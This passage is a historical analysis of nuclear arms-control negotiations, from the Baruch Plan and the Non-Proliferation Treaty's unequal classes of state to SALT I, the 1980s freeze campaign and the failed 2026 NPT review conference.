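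The United States could remove its lead in knowledge only by teaching other countries. If the treaty collapsed, it could take back the plants on its own soil but not the knowledge it had shared. Barnard and colleagues therefore treated knowledge separately from physical facilities and proposed to release it in stages. The commission would need some theoretical information before it could discuss the plan. Acheson's committee estimated that this first disclosure might save a well-equipped country as much as one year out of five. The United States would disclose the design of the bomb last.

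The United States would have made the first disclosure, though a small one, and would have withheld the most important information until the end. The Soviet Union would have made its most sensitive disclosures near the beginning, including a survey of its uranium. Like the United States, it could not have taken back what it disclosed.

Giving up physical facilities was not fully reversible either. Acheson told Ross that stopping the production of bomb material was not as simple as sinking navies. The United States had built its plants under the pressure of war, and he doubted that it could make such an investment again.

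### The vote and its aftermath

In December Baruch submitted the conclusions he wanted the commission to adopt, and Gromyko forwarded them to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946). The conclusions kept the staged transition and the rule against vetoes, and let the commission decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin. This was fairer than leaving the decision to Washington alone, but the Soviet Union could expect to lose any vote on it.

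On 30 December 1946 the commission approved its report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote is weak evidence that the plan was fair, though Truman called it "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". Two months earlier Acheson had doubted whether Baruch really had ten votes, and said he had definite information that the British disagreed with Baruch's position. In a *Memorandum of Conversation* (1946), Baruch's aide Franklin Lindsay recorded that Acheson wanted the report to be interim, not final. Lindsay and Hancock suggested that it set out both sides' positions without forcing the Soviet government to take a public stand, which might make it easier for the Soviets to change their minds later.

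The Soviet veto in the Security Council meant the plan could not go ahead. Debate continued into 1948 with no real prospect of agreement. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The combined American and Soviet stock of warheads grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Britain, France and China had all tested bombs by the end of 1964, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty divided its members into nuclear and non-nuclear states.

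The Soviet Union's prospects without an agreement were much better than Japan's had been. Japan accepted an inferior ratio because its navy minister believed that a race would ruin the country. The Soviet Union could build its own bomb, and did so four years after Hiroshima. In September 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson estimated in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that this would take four to twenty years. He thought the exact date mattered much less than whether the Soviet Union would be a willing partner when it got the bomb, and he was prepared to approach Moscow early and gamble on its good faith.

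### Whether either side meant it

Historians disagree about Baruch's motives. Zaidi and Dafoe, who draw heavily on Gregg Herken's history *The Winning Weapon*, suggest that he may have wanted to put his own name to the plan, protect the United States if the Soviet Union reneged, and keep private industry involved. They contrast this with Shane Maddock's view that Baruch designed the plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the consultants believed in their scheme, but conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda.

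These views conflict less than they seem to, because the people involved wanted different things. Oppenheimer thought the plan "entirely incompatible" with the Soviet system, yet Hancock records him recommending "an honorable proposal" to find out whether the Soviet government was willing to cooperate. But a refusal would prove very little, because a government bent on getting the bomb would reject the plan, and so might one that was willing to disarm but afraid to make itself vulnerable first.

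The evidence on Stalin points more clearly towards refusal. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway cites cables from Stalin's files showing that in November 1946 Stalin approved Molotov's proposal for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Holloway warns against reading this as a wish for agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and he wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly. A scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation had complained in October that Moscow appeared to oppose verification altogether, so the new position may have been mainly for show.

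A Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, told Lindsay more bluntly in private that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. Lindsay concluded that even an end to American bomb production would not persuade the Soviet Union to accept inspection. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, but added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Gromyko's account does not settle whether Stalin would have refused any terms, or refused because he expected the Americans to cheat by keeping their weapons at the last step. The first seems more likely. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had several causes, any of which might have been enough.

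### The order of concessions

The negotiations would probably have failed anyway, so their failure cannot show that a better sequence would have succeeded. The documents do show how much freedom the negotiators had over the sequence. Barnard and colleagues thought that some steps had to come in a fixed order, with control of uranium first. They thought the timing of the American concessions might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether the controls worked.

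The United States could therefore have offered to stop making bombs on the day the Authority began to take control of uranium. It would have kept its existing bombs until the controls were shown to work, and the Soviet Union would have received something immediate in exchange for giving up its programme. The transition would then have been an ordinary standstill, in which the two sides were unequal but the gap could not grow. Lindsay may have been right that Moscow would have refused this too, but refusing these terms would have been much better evidence of Soviet intentions than refusing Baruch's.

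In general, the leader should stop adding to its lead when the trailing state stops trying to catch up, even if it gives up the lead itself only later. Neither side should have to make a large, irreversible disclosure while the other's main concession is still only a promise. That requires dividing the process into small steps, each with a test that the leader cannot redefine or judge alone. If the steps are strictly conditional on one another, however, a dispute over one can stop all the rest. An American plan of December 1945, which Secretary of State James Byrnes took to Moscow, had allowed the process to move to the next stage before the previous one was complete.

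Even with small steps, the United States would eventually have had to give up its last bombs without being sure that nobody had hidden one. The consultants' best answer was a strategic balance of plants across countries. If one country cheated, the others could take over the plants on their own territory and would not have to depend on a former leader to protect them.

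## The two classes of state in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1946 the Soviet Union did not yet have a nuclear bomb and refused to forgo building one. Twenty years later it had thousands, and it shared the American interest in keeping other countries from building their own. The two governments together drafted the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970. It now has 191 parties. It has lasted more than three times as long as the naval ratios, and states without nuclear weapons have complained throughout that it is unfair.

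### How the treaty draws the line

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. China first tested a bomb in October 1964, just over two years before the cut-off. Testing a weapon after the cut-off does not change a state's class, so India, which then had a civil nuclear programme but no bomb, could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

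The two classes have different duties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, checks some of them.

| Article | Whose duty | Promise | Deadline | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states | Not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help a non-nuclear state to get them | Immediate | Nobody |
| II | Non-nuclear states | Not to receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them | Immediate | IAEA, under Article III |
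| III | Non-nuclear states | To accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material | Agreement in force within 18 months of the start of talks | IAEA |
| IV | All parties | To facilitate the "fullest possible" exchange of peaceful nuclear technology | None | Nobody |
| VI | All parties | To negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament | None | Nobody |

Only the non-nuclear states make promises that are both precise and inspected. Article I, which binds the nuclear-weapon states, is also precise, but no inspector visits those states to verify it. In 1967 India's delegate pointed out that it forbids helping a non-nuclear state to build weapons but not helping another nuclear-weapon state. He thought this omission might be a drafting error. The wording stayed, and the United States has continued to help Britain with its nuclear forces.

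Articles IV and VI are much looser. Article IV does not specify how much technology counts as the "fullest possible" amount, and a government that negotiates sincerely for fifty years without result has not obviously broken Article VI. The parties can hold a review conference every five years, but they decide by consensus, so any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block a finding against itself. An amendment also needs the approval of all five, so the non-nuclear states cannot write a deadline into Article VI on their own. Any party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, until the parties made it permanent in 1995.

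The NPT is a more unequal freeze than the 1922 naval treaty, which capped all its parties, including the leaders. The NPT bars the non-nuclear states from having any nuclear weapons but sets no limit on how many the five nuclear-weapon states may build.

### India's case for a standstill

The non-aligned states, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, had tried to prevent this. In November 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted five principles for the treaty, among them a balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. No state voted against them, according to *U.N. General Assembly Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966), and neither superpower was among the five that abstained. But the draft that the two superpowers presented in August 1967, after about a year of talks with their allies, mentioned disarmament only in its preamble.

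India's delegate, V. C. Trivedi, criticised that draft a month later in a speech recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967). He argued that there could be no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other", and that the draft gave five states a licence to keep building nuclear weapons. He wanted every state to stop making them, which would have frozen existing stocks.

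India was thus asking for a standstill, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would have kept tens of thousands of warheads between them and India would have had none. Trivedi acknowledged that the threat from existing weapons would remain. He would have liked a disarmament programme in the treaty, but he knew the nuclear powers would refuse one, so he asked for an article affirming their resolve to disarm. In public, at least, India was prepared to accept the nuclear powers' lead for the time being, provided that they stopped adding to it.

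In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967), Trivedi objected to describing this as compensation for India's signature and insisted that nobody wanted compensation. He argued that only a halt in production by every state would stop the bomb from spreading, and recalled that British and French delegates had said the same in the 1950s, before France and China built their own bombs. If he was right, reactors and security guarantees could not substitute for a halt, because they would leave the cause of the spread in place.

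His prediction has not held up well. In the 1960s, some forecasters expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within twenty years. Today nine do, although the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states never agreed to stop production. But India is one of the other four, and China's bomb was one of its reasons for building its own.

India also objected to the treaty's ban on "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which engineers then hoped to use for large excavations. Non-nuclear states would have to buy this service from the nuclear powers. *NPT@50*, a historical brief from IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi, traces the phrase "atomic apartheid" to Indian speeches on this point in 1967 and 1968. Indian politicians later used "nuclear apartheid" for the treaty as a whole, and others adopted the term. Jayantha Dhanapala, the Sri Lankan diplomat who presided over the 1995 conference,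 wrote in his memoirs that there was little hope for non-proliferation under such rules.

### What India wrote in private

Indian documents from April 1968 show that other considerations also mattered. In *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Haksar (1968), the prime minister's secretary, wrote that India should judge the treaty by its own interests and pointed out that China, a hostile neighbour, would not be signing. India's UN delegates were to vote for any proposal that strengthened the disarmament terms, then explain that it did not go far enough for India to sign. Haksar thought it "safe to predict" that no proposal would go far enough.

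IDSA also examines a franker note by the diplomat M. A. Husain. Husain thought it hard to justify putting disarmament measures into a treaty about the spread of weapons, but advised India to keep arguing for them because this justified its decision not to sign. He also warned against overemphasizing the Chinese threat, since the nuclear powers might respond by offering India better security guarantees. IDSA concludes that India had decided to reject the treaty before the final draft appeared, and used idealistic language to disguise its interests.

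That goes a little too far. Haksar repeated the main public objections in a top-secret paper for the prime minister, where he had no foreign audience to impress. He wrote that the treaty did nothing about growing arsenals and put inspectors only in the states without weapons. He also wrote that India had as much right to nuclear weapons as anyone, though having them was neither necessary nor desirable. He seems to have both believed the argument and found it useful. But judging by the papers, a stronger Article VI was very unlikely to have won India's signature.

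Other governments, including Romania, made the same complaint but still signed. Romania's delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that without binding steps towards disarmament, the treaty would perpetuate the nuclear threat and legalise the division of the world into two classes. These objections had some effect, because the final treaty contains Article VI, which the August 1967 draft did not.

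### China changes sides

China was at first hostile to the treaty for different reasons. Trivedi told the committee that Beijing had declared complete opposition to any non-proliferation treaty, and quoted it as calling nuclear weapons an encouragement to "revolutionary peoples". The People's Republic was then outside the United Nations and on bad terms with both superpowers. Unlike India, it was in the treaty's favoured class, the nuclear-weapon states, from the start.

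China and France joined in 1992. China did not have to give up any warheads or accept the inspections that the treaty imposes on non-nuclear states, and it gained recognition as a lawful nuclear power. Its accession is therefore not evidence that anyone had met the non-nuclear states' objections.

China still presents itself as a trailing state when it deals with the United States. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that China's disarmament chief rejected an American proposal at the conference for multilateral arms talks, calling it an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others. The United States does have more warheads than China, but China was rapidly building up its own nuclear forces, which the treaty forbids non-nuclear parties to do.

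### What the non-nuclear states received

The best reply to the charge of unfairness is that non-nuclear states benefit mainly from each other's promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. Argentina and Brazil, for example, had nuclear programmes that worried outsiders. Each country had more to fear from a nuclear-armed neighbour than from another thousand American warheads. Under Article II, each promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and gets the same promise from the other, with inspectors to check compliance. This benefit does not depend on whether the five nuclear-weapon states disarm.

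The pattern of membership supports this reply. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. An IAEA record of the vote lists Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia against, and Argentina, Brazil, France, India, Saudi Arabia and Spain among those abstaining. Of the 25 states that voted against or abstained, all except India have since joined. Israel and Pakistan also remain outside the treaty, as does South Sudan, which became independent only in 2011.

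It is hard to say how freely the non-nuclear states joined. The superpowers, Britain and Canada all pressed India to reconsider, and most governments were less able than India to resist such pressure. But India did refuse, and the consequences were bearable. The United States would not trade nuclear materials with it for about thirty years. Judged by whether a state could refuse without severe punishment, consent to the NPT was freer than France's consent to the naval ratios.

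The security guarantees were real but uneven. Tannenwald distinguishes states with their own nuclear weapons, allies under another state's nuclear protection, and the rest, which have to rely on law and moral restraint. In June 1968 the Security Council adopted Resolution 255, which offered help to non-nuclear parties that came under nuclear attack. Any such help would need the agreement of the permanent members, one of which might be the attacker. The five nuclear-weapon states have also promised, with exceptions, not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties, but those promises are outside the treaty and their terms have changed. Trivedi had warned that assurances were not the same as security, and for a state without a nuclear ally he was largely right.

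Non-nuclear states also received technical aid. In the 1960s and 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union supplied research reactors to nearly sixty countries, although these programmes began before the treaty and were only partly due to it. Later disputes concerned enrichment, the process that makes reactor fuel and, if taken further, bomb material. The United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich in exchange for American cooperation. South Korea resented that the United States refused it permission to enrich while allowing Japan to do so. Tannenwald accepts that limiting enrichment makes sense for preventing proliferation, but says that to non-nuclear states it looks like the "haves" denying others a technology they already have.

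### The record on disarmament

Article VI called for an early end to the arms race, but nuclear stockpiles grew for most of the treaty's first two decades. By the usual estimates, the world had nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and well over 60,000 in the mid-1980s. Deep cuts followed, and by about 2020 the five nuclear-weapon states had roughly 13,000.

Those cuts are the strongest point in the nuclear powers' favour, though they resulted more from the end of the Cold War and bargaining between Washington and Moscow than from any pressure the non-nuclear states could apply. The powers that made them also planned to stay armed. Tannenwald notes that the Obama administration combined modest reductions under its New START treaty with Russia and heavy spending on modernising the American arsenal, and that Britain and France signed a fifty-year pact on maintaining theirs.

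Efforts to make the promise more definite had little lasting success. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, advised unanimously that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them. The opinion was not binding and set no deadline. At the 2000 review conference the nuclear powers agreed to thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, but in 2005 the United States and others refused to acknowledge any obligation to carry them out.

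The Nuclear Suppliers Group did a different kind of damage in 2008, when it exempted India from its rule against nuclear trade with states outside the treaty. This group of exporting countries had formed mainly in response to India's first nuclear test. India had agreed to separate its civil and military plants and open the civil ones to inspectors. It kept its weapons and could build more. Indian leaders believed the exemption corrected an old injustice, and Tannenwald thinks their view is partly justified. But it gave India, which had refused to sign the treaty, much of what other states had received for signing. Pakistan asked for the same exemption, did not get it, and blocked talks on ending the production of bomb material.

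In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which a large group of non-nuclear states had written to ban the weapons for everyone. No nuclear-armed state has joined. Because nearly all its members had already renounced the bomb, the treaty works mainly as a protest against the Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of state. It has not removed any warheads, but the vote showed that most of the world's governments do not regard the five recognized nuclear-weapon states as permanent exceptions.

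New START expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. In May, the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) reported that the American and Russian arsenals had no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and that no negotiations were under way to set any. Russia had offered to respect the old limits for another year, while the United States wanted talks that included China. Each could blame the other, but together they were no longer meeting Article VI even on its narrowest reading, which requires only that they negotiate.

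### Two failures in May 2026

The eleventh review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. In the final dispute, the United States insisted on a paragraph stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no way to resolve the dispute and did not put the text to a decision.

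The failure over disarmament had already happened by then, in the drafting. Flatoff and Kimball describe the five nuclear-weapon states working together to remove specific commitments, even as they quarrelled about almost everything else. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what disappeared or became weaker between the first draft and the last, including the urgency of disarmament, a successor to New START, a halt in the production of bomb material, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The last draft called for "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control discussions, which was weaker than what the five had accepted decades earlier in Article VI.

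The two failures were largely independent. If the United States and Iran had settled their dispute over the paragraph, the conference might have adopted the last draft, though Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, an account of the final day, cautions that other disagreements could still have blocked it. Whether or not it was adopted, the non-nuclear states would have gained almost nothing on disarmament. If the five nuclear-weapon states had accepted every demand about their arsenals, the argument over Iran would still have prevented consensus.

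None of the last three conferences formally broke down over Article VI. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to a Ukrainian nuclear plant it occupied. The number of failed conferences is therefore weak evidence of whether the five have kept their promise, and the deleted passages are better evidence. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) predicts that many non-nuclear states will conclude that the five now care about the treaty only as a way to stop others from getting the bomb.

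### Joining a treaty and calling it unfair

In 1974 the Soviet delegate at the Geneva disarmament talks accused critics of the NPT of weakening it. Inga Thorsson of Sweden replied that the treaty was "discriminatory by nature" but still deserved every country's support (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, *Final Record of the Six Hundred and Fifty-First Meeting*, 1974). She said the nuclear powers were weakening it by neglecting Article VI.

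Her position was consistent, because the two judgements rest on different comparisons. Sweden had good reason to join, since it was better off with the treaty than in a world where any neighbour might build a bomb. It also had good reason to complain, since it would have been better off still if the five had kept their side of the agreement. Katō Tomosaburō and Katō Kanji had split over the naval ratio along similar lines, but a single government can hold both views.

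Some sceptics distrust the moral language. The Hudson Institute's *Haves and Have Nots Unfairness in Nuclear Weapons Possession* finds it odd that people so often discuss nuclear weapons in terms of fairness, when they have not usually discussed other technologies that way. But Japanese officers made a similar complaint about battleships when they called the ratio an unequal treaty. Perhaps people talk this way because a rule puts the inequality in writing.

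Tannenwald argues that complaints about the treaty's inequality make non-nuclear states less cooperative, even though the treaty has survived those complaints for so long. These states keep their Article II promises, but many resist stricter inspections, tighter rules on withdrawal and international control of fuel production, and they are slow to help the nuclear powers put pressure on Iran or North Korea. She accepts that security and commercial interests explain some of this reluctance, but attributes the rest to the inequality because these governments object to the new measures as unfair, not as ineffective. She writes that the end of the inequality may be a long way off, but "it cannot be nonexistent".

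Non-nuclear states' interest in their neighbours' restraint holds the treaty together, but it also makes it easy for the five nuclear-weapon states to neglect Article VI. A non-nuclear state that left in protest would lose that restraint long before its departure harmed the United States or Russia, so the threat to leave is not very credible. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. It did so in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

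## SALT I and the American nuclear freeze campaign

The United States and the Soviet Union had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to negotiate an end to their arms race. In 1972 they agreed on their first limits on strategic weapons, those that could reach the other country. By then they were close to equal, and they disagreed about who was ahead.

Each side argued, when a freeze did not suit it, that a freeze would lock in the other's lead. The National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, a survey of the debate, describes a 1964 American proposal for a partial freeze on strategic forces. The Soviet Union refused, saying the proposal would freeze it into strategic inferiority. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan rejected a freeze on the ground that it would do the same to the United States.

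### What the 1972 agreement froze

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements, signed on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles and had no expiry date. The Interim Agreement was a five-year standstill on missile launchers, meaning silos on land and launch tubes on submarines. The State Department (1972) set out its terms in a letter to President Richard Nixon.

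| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers allowed without retiring older launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers allowed if older launchers are retired | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The Soviet total on land included silos still under construction, which the Soviet Union was allowed to finish. Each additional submarine launcher had to replace an older launcher, so the totals could not rise above about 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. Neither side could convert silos for lighter missiles to hold modern heavy ones, which only the Soviet Union had. Both could replace the missiles inside their launchers with better ones, and the agreement did not limit bombers.

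Either side could leave the Interim Agreement on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests. The Americans also announced that failure to agree on fuller limits within five years could be grounds for leaving the ABM Treaty, which Moscow valued. This gave the United States, which had fewer launchers, some means of insisting on the promised negotiations. The talks were still unfinished when the five years ran out in 1977, but both governments continued to observe the limits.

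### Why Washington accepted lower numbers

The office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, prepared answers for critics in *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972). It mainly argued that the agreement did not block anything the United States was about to build. The country had no plans for more land-based launchers, and its next missile submarine could not be ready before 1978 even with maximum effort. The Soviet Union was building eight or nine submarines a year and could have had more than 1,000 modern submarine missiles within five years. Kissinger's office wanted people to compare the agreement with what would happen without one, rather than with an ideal treaty.

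The United States was also ahead in areas the agreement left open. It had about 450 B-52 bombers to the Soviet Union's 190 or so heavy bombers. It was also fitting its missiles with MIRVs, groups of warheads that separate in flight and hit different targets. The new Minuteman III missile would raise the number of warheads on the Minuteman force from about 1,100 to 2,100 without any new silos. Kissinger's office described the bargain by saying that "we are stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own".

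The best objection to this, which already appears in the same notes, is that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs once its engineers mastered the technique, while the United States could not catch up in launchers as long as the freeze lasted. If every Soviet land-based missile carried one warhead, the Soviet Union would have 1,618 warheads, fewer than the 2,100 on the American Minuteman force. But if both countries later put three warheads on every land-based missile, the Soviet Union would have 4,854 and the United States 3,162.

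American negotiators had tried to limit MIRVs too. They proposed a ban on testing and deployment. The Soviet side proposed a ban on production and deployment but refused the on-site inspections needed to check it. The Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV, so the American proposal would have left it permanently behind, while its own would have let it test until it caught up. It also rejected reductions to common numerical levels, partly because the United States had more warheads.

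Critics also disputed the baseline. A critique reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) argues that the administration compared the agreed levels only with forecasts for the next five years and purposely ignored the levels at the start of the talks. Soviet forces had grown during the negotiations, so the standstill rewarded the side that had kept building. This is a fair complaint about how the talks were run, but by 1972 the United States could no longer choose the 1969 balance, so the forecast was the right comparison for deciding whether to sign.

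The critics were right about MIRVs. Within ten years the Soviet Union had deployed three new types of land-based missile, including large ones with accurate multiple warheads, and American planners feared an attack on their own silos. Without the agreement, the Soviet Union might have had even more launchers for these missiles. The Interim Agreement was probably a good bargain for five years, but would have been a poor permanent settlement.

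### Senator Jackson and equal numbers

Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator who distrusted détente with Moscow, knew that he could not defeat the agreements, and only two senators voted against them. He instead proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that "would not limit the United States to levels of intercontinental strategic forces inferior to" the Soviet limits. The Senate passed the amendment by 56 votes to 35 on 11 September 1972.

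Jackson's definition of equality changed between August and September. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon quotes several versions in Arms Control Wonk's *The Jackson Amendment* (2009). In early August Jackson wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to have equal numbers of land-based and sea-based missiles. A week later he wanted equal launchers, taking account of throw-weight, the payload a missile can carry. By September he had added intercontinental bombers. Krepon thinks that Jackson gave far more weight to the Soviet advantage in land-based missiles than to the American advantages at sea and in the air, and that he wanted a standard he could later use to fault a treaty.

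The amendment influenced the 1974 Vladivostok agreement, in which the two governments set a common ceiling of 2,400 strategic missiles and bombers each. But Firmage and Henry point out in an analysis of the agreement that the ceiling left out American aircraft based in Europe that could strike the Soviet heartland, as well as British and French nuclear forces. Moscow could therefore complain that the United States had an advantage despite the equal ceiling. The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept equal ceilings and would have required Soviet cuts. Jackson still judged it badly deficient, and the Senate never ratified it.

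### A freeze on everything

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, began drafting a short paper called "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". Some peace groups were already asking the United States to unilaterally stop building nuclear weapons. Forsberg persuaded them to ask for a freeze by both superpowers, which she believed most Americans would support. She told Time in *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the proposal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral".

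SALT I had limited launchers but allowed the arms race to continue in warheads. Forsberg's freeze would have stopped the production of bomb material, the testing and assembly of warheads, and the testing, production and deployment of missiles and new nuclear bombers. Each side could still have repaired old weapons or replaced them with others of the same type, but could have built new submarines only to carry existing missiles. The freeze would thus have halted improvements in weapons as well as growth in their numbers, with negotiated reductions to follow.

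Supporters argued that such a broad ban would be easier to verify than a partial one. Inspectors would not have to count permitted missiles or decide whether a new model broke the rules, because any production would be a violation. Satellites could watch known factories, and international inspectors already checked civil nuclear plants. With perhaps 20,000 to 30,000 warheads on each side, a few secret ones would make little difference. The Reagan administration replied that nobody could verify a ban on making warheads, even with very intrusive inspection, and that the United States, as an open society, would comply while the Soviet Union might not. Some analysts who had supported SALT also doubted that either government would admit the inspectors that a complete freeze required.

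The idea spread through local votes. The historian Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that the freeze won in 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on it in 1980, and in 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings in March 1982. Nearly a million people joined a rally in New York on 12 June 1982. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it, in referendums covering about a third of the American electorate. Support averaged 72% in polls in 1983.

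Congress was more divided. In August 1982 the House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 to 202. On 4 May 1983 it passed one by 278 to 149, but only after opponents had attached a long list of amendments. One was meant to prevent American forces from being held to lower limits than Soviet forces, much as Jackson had wanted. Another required the freeze to end if reductions did not follow within a set period. Many of the amendments were meant to undermine the proposal, but this one addressed a real weakness, since a side content with the frozen levels would otherwise have no reason to negotiate further. The resolution was not binding, and in October the Senate set aside a freeze amendment by 58 to 40.

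### Reagan's objection

At a press conference on 31 March 1982, Reagan said that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority" on balance, so a freeze would be disadvantageous and even dangerous (Reagan Library, 1982). He accepted that some American forces would survive a Soviet attack, but said that the Soviets could absorb the retaliation and strike again. He also argued that a freeze would prevent reductions, because a country that was ahead would have no incentive to make them. As an example, he said that the Soviet Union, which had 300 intermediate-range missiles with 900 warheads in Europe, had shown no interest in reducing them until NATO decided to deploy missiles of its own.

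The claim of superiority surprised some of his allies. Time noted in *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* that it went well beyond anything his recent predecessors had said. According to the Texas Observer (1982), even Jackson repudiated it. Jackson still opposed an immediate freeze and co-sponsored a resolution to cut both sides to equal levels before freezing them.

The campaign's leaders replied that the forces were roughly equal overall. Both sides could find figures to support their case, and they agreed on most of the figures.

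| Measure, early 1980s | Ahead |
|---|---|
| Strategic missiles | Soviet Union |
| Size of land-based missiles | Soviet Union |
| Strategic warheads | United States |
| Intercontinental bombers | United States |
| Long-range cruise missiles | United States |
| Land-based intermediate-range missiles in Europe | Soviet Union |

Reagan's supporters gave most weight to the large Soviet land-based missiles, which could destroy American silos quickly. They pointed out that the Soviet Union had deployed three new types of intercontinental missile in a decade when the United States had deployed none. Forsberg's supporters gave more weight to the weapons that would survive an attack. American submarines carried a large share of the country's warheads, and each side could destroy the other's cities many times over. Forsberg accepted that both forces were partly vulnerable, but said neither side could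 threaten a disarming first strike, and called this "a stable balance".

On this view, the danger lay in the next generation of weapons. The United States was developing the MX, Trident II and Pershing II, missiles meant to be accurate enough to destroy protected military targets. Such "counterforce" weapons give an opponent a reason to fire its own missiles early in a crisis, before they are destroyed. In *The freeze and the counterforce race*, Feiveson and von Hippel quote President Jimmy Carter's 1980 warning to Congress that the Soviet Union might respond by preparing to launch on warning of an attack. A false alarm could then start a war. Forsberg argued in *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze* that a freeze would preserve parity and prevent this.

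Parity seems the better description of the strategic forces, but some critics who accepted it still had a good argument against the freeze. Forsberg's proposal left out non-nuclear air defences and anti-submarine weapons, so the Soviet Union could keep improving its defences against American bombers while the United States could not improve the bombers. The critics also thought it unwise to lock in silo-based forces that both sides considered vulnerable, since the freeze would forbid safer replacements along with more threatening ones. Supporters answered that foreseeable defences would do little to stop retaliation, and the House added air defences to its version. This covered part of what Forsberg had left out but made the freeze harder to negotiate and verify.

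By the early 1980s, the timing of a freeze also favoured the Soviet Union. The 1972 standstill on launchers had mostly stopped Soviet programmes, because the United States had not been building launchers. Ten years later, the Soviet Union had completed a large round of modernisation and the United States was about to begin one, so a freeze would have stopped two new American bombers and several new missiles. The Soviet government, which had refused a freeze in 1964, proposed a comprehensive one at the United Nations in October 1983. The General Assembly endorsed it by 84 votes to 19.

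### Brezhnev's moratorium on the SS-20

The imbalance was clearest in Europe. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded in December 1979 with a "dual-track" decision to offer talks and, if they failed, deploy American Pershing II and cruise missiles from 1983. In February 1981 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev proposed that both sides stop installing new medium-range missiles while they negotiated. On 16 March 1982 he announced that the Soviet Union had stopped deploying such missiles in its European territory.

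NATO had no equivalent missiles in place, so a mutual moratorium would have kept it from deploying any. A critic quoted in The Press's *West sees Soviet missile freeze as propaganda ploy* (1982) complained that the Soviets wanted "to freeze the score for the rest of the game". An analyst at the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London agreed that the Soviet freeze announcement was partly propaganda, but thought it also showed a real wish to speed up the talks.

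Brezhnev denied that the Soviet Union was ahead. In 1979 he declared that a balance already existed in Europe, and the Soviet count included NATO's nuclear-capable aircraft and the British and French missiles. Soviet generals had to plan for those forces even if an American table listed only land-based missiles. Still, aircraft were slower and had to get past air defences, and NATO had nothing comparable to the SS-20.

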